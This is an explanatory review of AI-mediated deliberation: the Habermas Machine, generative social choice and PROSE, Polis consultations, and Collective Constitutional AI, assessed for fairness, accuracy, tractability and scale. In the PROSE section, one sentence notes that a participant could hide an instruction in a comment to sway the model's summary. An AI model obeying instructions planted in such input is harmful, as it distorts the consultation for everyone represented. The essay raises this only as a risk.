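The simulated election uses the Schulze method. Near-duplicate candidates cannot distort its result, as they can under the Borda rule. The method also takes little computation, since the standard algorithm needs about 33,000 elementary steps for 32 candidates.

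The Schulze method also picks any candidate that beats every other one head to head. In the earlier example of assisted dying, it would therefore pick answer A, which is worthless to 49 per cent of users. In a group of five, three people with the same favourite can decide the vote. The voting rule does little to protect a minority, so any protection has to come from the range of candidates the model writes and from the round of criticism.

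To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length. However, the mediators were not professionals, and this comparison did not include the round of criticism.

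Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by human mediators. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the machine writes statements people will endorse, but weaker evidence that it treats minorities better than a human mediator would.

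### Majority and minority opinion

The round of criticism seems to help the minority. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how much weight the statements gave each side. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its weight was 29 per cent in the initial statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

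These weights are approximate because a written opinion's position on the scale correlated only moderately (0.64) with the writer's rating of the issue. The scale also cannot show whether a statement keeps the minority's reasons or only softens the majority's conclusion.

Participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether they were simply rewarding the extra effort they had put in, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the criticisms. Participants preferred the statements that used the criticisms.

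The discussions also changed people's minds. On average, the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Reading one another's opinions without a mediator had no such effect. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

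After reading the final text, which gave the minority more than its proportional weight, people moved towards the majority somewhat more often than away from it. The initial majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they read favoured the majority view.

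The team also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. After three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the prison population had risen from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

Unlike most citizens' assemblies, the one held with the Habermas Machine had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase. The machine does not check facts, so if all five members of a group believe a false statistic, it may well appear in their common statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a framework for assessing democratic AI systems, notes that the machine does not inform participants and assumes they are already informed. The participants' convergence is evidence of agreement, but nobody measured whether it brought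 them closer to the truth.

Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews two arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a settled disagreement. This answers the objection when the statement does report the disagreement. But the machine selects for endorsement, and people who disagree can also endorse a statement because it is vague.

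### From five people to thousands

Five people could deliberate without a machine mediator, so much of the mediator's promise depends on larger groups. Tessler and colleagues point out that Gemini 1.5, a later Google model, could process a thousand opinions at once, but they did not test groups that large. A statement that satisfies five people may have to become much blander to satisfy a thousand.

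In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) relate this to political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which holds that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to combine. They suggest dividing a thousand residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each level, which would make mistakes easier to find than in one summary of a thousand opinions.

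The design can drop views held by small minorities. If one person at every table holds a certain view and each table's statement leaves it out, the view disappears at the first level, even though 100 people hold it. A system that read all the opinions together could at least detect that these people form a group.

People's time is another limit. At 15 minutes a question, a million participants would spend 250,000 hours on each one, however fast the model worked. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators in general speed up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Agents that speak for individuals would save this time, but could give more influence to people with pushier agents. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should instead support the human relationships that define democratic participation. The Habermas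 Machine does little to support these relationships, since participants never talk to one another.

### Generative social choice

A list of statements can represent people who disagree without asking them to endorse the same text. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method for writing such a list, which they call a slate. Ordinary voting rules need a fixed set of candidates, but here any statement that somebody could write is a candidate. The method explores this enormous set by asking a language model two kinds of query:

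- A discriminative query asks how much person $i$ would agree with statement $\alpha$. The true answer is the person's utility, $u_i(\alpha)$.
- A generative query asks for the statement that a given number of people in a group would like as much as possible, judged by the least satisfied of them.

Suppose 100 people want a slate of five statements to represent them. The method first searches for the statement that would get the strongest support from any group of 20. It adds this statement to the slate, counts those 20 people as represented, and repeats the search among the rest until nobody is left.

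If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation, a stronger version of justified representation. For $n$ people and $k$ statements, this condition requires a way to assign equal numbers of people to each statement, with person $i$ assigned to $\omega(i)$, that leaves no large group with a shared complaint. A group $S$ has such a complaint if it contains at least $n/k$ people and there is some statement $\alpha$ and some level of utility $\theta$ for which

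$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

To prove this, suppose 20 people would all rate a missing statement at least 4, but all rate their assigned statements below 4. Consider the moment when the method set aside the first of them. All 20 were still available, so the model could have written the missing statement. The statement it did write must therefore have had 20 supporters who rated it at least 4, including the person set aside. This contradicts the assumption that this person rated their assigned statement below 4.

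The threshold is again sharp, so group Z, with 19 of 100 people, would be one short of the 20 it needs.

### Queries that cannot include everyone

With perfect queries, the method runs in polynomial time, but its prompts have to describe every remaining participant. Fish and colleagues also studied what happens if a prompt can include only some of them. If each generative query can cover only an eighth of the participants, no method can guarantee a representative slate with fewer than

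$$\frac{2}{k}\,e^{n/(12k)}$$

generative queries. For 10,000 people and five statements, this is about $10^{72}$. The proof relies on an artificial population with a vast number of statements, each of which appeals to the people in one prompt and hardly anybody else. A popular statement is then very hard to find.

Real opinions probably have more structure. If their VC dimension is $d$, which limits how freely statements can divide people into supporters and opponents, random samples of participants are enough. The necessary sample size is of the order of

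$$k^4\left(d + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. The total number of participants doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample would do for a town or a country.

The sample may still be large. If people's views vary along three dimensions and they prefer statements closer to their own position, $d$ is 4. With five statements, a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the omitted constant assumed to be 1, the sample is about 12,000 people. At 65 words each, their opinions would fill a prompt of almost 800,000 words. Ten statements would require about 17 times as many people, so the guarantee scales badly with the number of statements, although it scales well with the population.

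### Two pilots

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues tested the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They asked 100 Americans for their views and used GPT-4 to produce a slate of five statements. Another 100 Americans rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 raters to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the raters, 75 said their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

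Checking the slate with new people is a strength, because the result does not depend on the model's own predictions. But the topic was easy, since four of the five statements stressed privacy and users' control over their data, and none opposed personalisation altogether. A single statement might also have satisfied many participants, though each of the five groups clearly preferred its own.

A later version of the paper reports a harder test, on abortion policy. Fish and colleagues again used separate samples of 100 Americans to write and judge the slate. Of the 100 judges, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The two pilots used different rating scales, so their results do not show that the method did worse on abortion. The second result suggests that a slate can represent people even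 on a divisive issue, at least in a sample of this size.

GPT-4's predictions were less impressive than the final slates. In the chatbot pilot, the researchers hid one of each participant's six ratings of example statements and asked the model to predict it from the rest of the survey. Most predictions were within one step on a five-point scale. But when a participant had chosen the lowest rating, the model gave that rating an average probability of only 33 per cent and the two highest ratings a combined 24 per cent. Such errors can make the method count a statement's opponents as supporters and set them aside as already represented.

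GPT-4 also had trouble with generative queries. When it read everyone's views at once, it tended to write bland statements, apparently because they were written to appeal to everyone. Giving it the views of small, like-minded groups as well, and picking the best of several drafts, produced better results.

### What prediction errors do to the guarantee

In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much fairness such errors cost. They allow four kinds of error:

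- predicted ratings may be wrong by up to $\beta$ points;
- a new statement may please its supporters by up to $\delta$ points less than it should;
- it may have only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best statement would have;
- the model may overlook longer statements, as if the word limit were only a fraction $\mu$ of its real size.

Their method can still leave a group with a complaint, but only if the group is smaller than $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times the size that normally entitles a group to a statement, or if the missing statement would be no more than $2\beta + \delta$ points better for its members. The prediction error $\beta$ is doubled because the model can overrate the statement people receive and underrate the one they would prefer.

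If predictions on a scale from 1 to 6 can be wrong by one point and statements have 80 per cent of the support they could have, a group that would normally need 20 members to be covered by the guarantee needs 25, and the method may miss an improvement of two points. If predictions can be wrong by two points and statements can fall short by one, the method may miss an improvement of five points, so the guarantee rules nothing out because five points is the full length of the scale.

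No other method could guarantee a smaller gap with queries this inaccurate. The link between preference accuracy and fairness is therefore proven here, but only for the worst case. In simulations, the slates came much closer to proportionality than the theorem guarantees.

Boehmer and colleagues also allow a slate to have a fixed total number of words instead of a fixed number of statements. Suppose nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length, one for each view, would suggest that the views were equally common. The stricter condition gives the majority's view 90 per cent of the words. In a 160-word slate, the tenth person would get 16 words, which is enough to state an objection but hardly enough to explain it.

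### Consultations and their summaries

The largest consultation systems in use rely mainly on votes. In Polis, an online platform that governments in Taiwan and Australia have used, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people with similar voting patterns and reports which statements are typical of each group and which have support across groups. The United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in peacebuilding. Voting on a statement takes seconds, so these systems can include many people, but a vote does not record the reasons behind it.

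A language model can read the reasons and write a summary. The easiest way is to paste in all the comments and ask for a summary that represents them proportionally. Boehmer and colleagues compared this with PROSE, their implementation of generative social choice, on comments from a Polis consultation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Both used GPT-4o. The table shows how satisfied people would be with their assigned statement, from 1 to 6, and how many of the alternative statements tested would have given a large enough group a valid complaint:

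| Method | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction at the lower quartile | Statements causing a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.54 | 3.00 | 5% |
| One prompt with all the comments | 3.06 | 2.00 | 13% |
| Sorting people into clusters, then one statement for each | 2.79 | 2.00 | 37% |
| One prompt with no comments, only the topic | 2.54 | 2.00 | 32% |

On three sets of 80 patients' reviews of medicines, the single prompt did even worse, with 36 to 65 per cent of the statements tested producing complaints, compared with 10 to 19 per cent for PROSE. A fluent summary can therefore fail to represent people proportionally even when the prompt asks for it.

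The size of PROSE's advantage is uncertain because the satisfaction scores for these summaries came from GPT-4o rather than from participants, though with a different prompt from the one PROSE used. The alternative statements came from PROSE's own drafts, which may have favoured PROSE, but the single-prompt summaries benefited from an assignment based on the final scores. The Bowling Green test covered only 41 people, chosen so that their suggestions overlapped.

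Boehmer and colleagues take the higher scores at the lower quartile as a sign that PROSE represents minorities well. This is plausible, but the least satisfied quarter of participants may include people who hold the majority opinion for an unusual reason. A direct test would identify people with a rare view beforehand and ask them whether the summary included it accurately. Such a test matters because the *PERSPECTRA* benchmark found that newer models also make mistakes about viewpoints.

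PROSE also takes a lot of computation. It processed 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens per slate, for at most 80 people, and took 31 to 65 minutes. It began to perform worse when a query included too many people with diverse opinions. Because participants' comments go straight into the prompt, somebody could hide an instruction in a comment to influence the summary. The researchers recommend using such slates only to inform decisions, not to make them.

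### Public constitutions

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, consulted roughly 1,000 Americans to produce principles for training a language model. Participants used Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those with broad support, and reworded them as principles. It then trained one model on this public constitution and another, in the same way, on principles written at Anthropic.

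Polis found two groups of like-minded voters, and the team favoured statements that both supported. The measure it used multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_g \frac{1 + \text{agree}_g(s)}{2 + \text{votes}_g(s)}.$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. With many votes, a statement supported by 60 per cent of each group scores about 0.36, while one supported by 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other scores about 0.27. If the groups are equal in size, both statements have the same average support. Like equal approval, the measure favours statements that opposing sides both accept.

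About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. On a test of social bias covering nine categories, such as age, disability and religion, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

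The method leaves out contested principles. If one group wanted a chatbot to defend a patient's right to assisted dying and the other wanted it to warn against the practice, both principles would score badly and the constitution might include neither. The developer's choices or the model's earlier training would then determine how the chatbot handles the question that divided people most. Participants also voted on each statement separately, so broad support for individual statements doesn't establish that people would support the whole document or agree on what to do when two principles conflict.

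Developers have continued to ask for public input. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams, including the one behind the pilot on chatbot personalisation, to design ways for the public to take part. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the programme and finds that the teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions. It encourages other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some changes.

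In these exercises, the company still decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. For Claude's 2026 constitution, Anthropic relied on narrower input than the 2023 project had collected. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single institution. Communities could then keep principles that a national consultation would drop for lack of consensus, but each would need the means to consult its members and adapt a model.

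### The systems against the four goals

| System | Fairness | Accuracy | Tractability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Revised statements gave minorities a weight of 36% for a 29% share, but the voting rule favours majorities | Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time; it does not check facts | An election among 32 candidates takes about 33,000 steps | Tested only in small groups; each person spends about 15 minutes per question |
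| Generative social choice | Proportional if queries are perfect; 93 and 84 of 100 people felt well represented in two pilots | Most predicted ratings were within one step, with larger errors for some strong opponents | Polynomial with perfect queries that cover everyone; exponential in the worst case if each covers an eighth | Sample size need not grow with the population, but PROSE used up to 25.4 million tokens for at most 80 people |
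| Collective Constitutional AI | Favours principles that both opinion groups support and drops contested ones | About as good as the in-house model on language and mathematics, with less social bias | Needs only vote counts and a simple formula to score statements | About 1,000 people's votes shaped a whole model, but all of them lived in one country |
| Summary from a single prompt | 13% to 65% of the alternative statements tested gave a group a valid complaint | Lower predicted satisfaction than PROSE on all four datasets | One query | Cheap, but every comment has to fit in the prompt |
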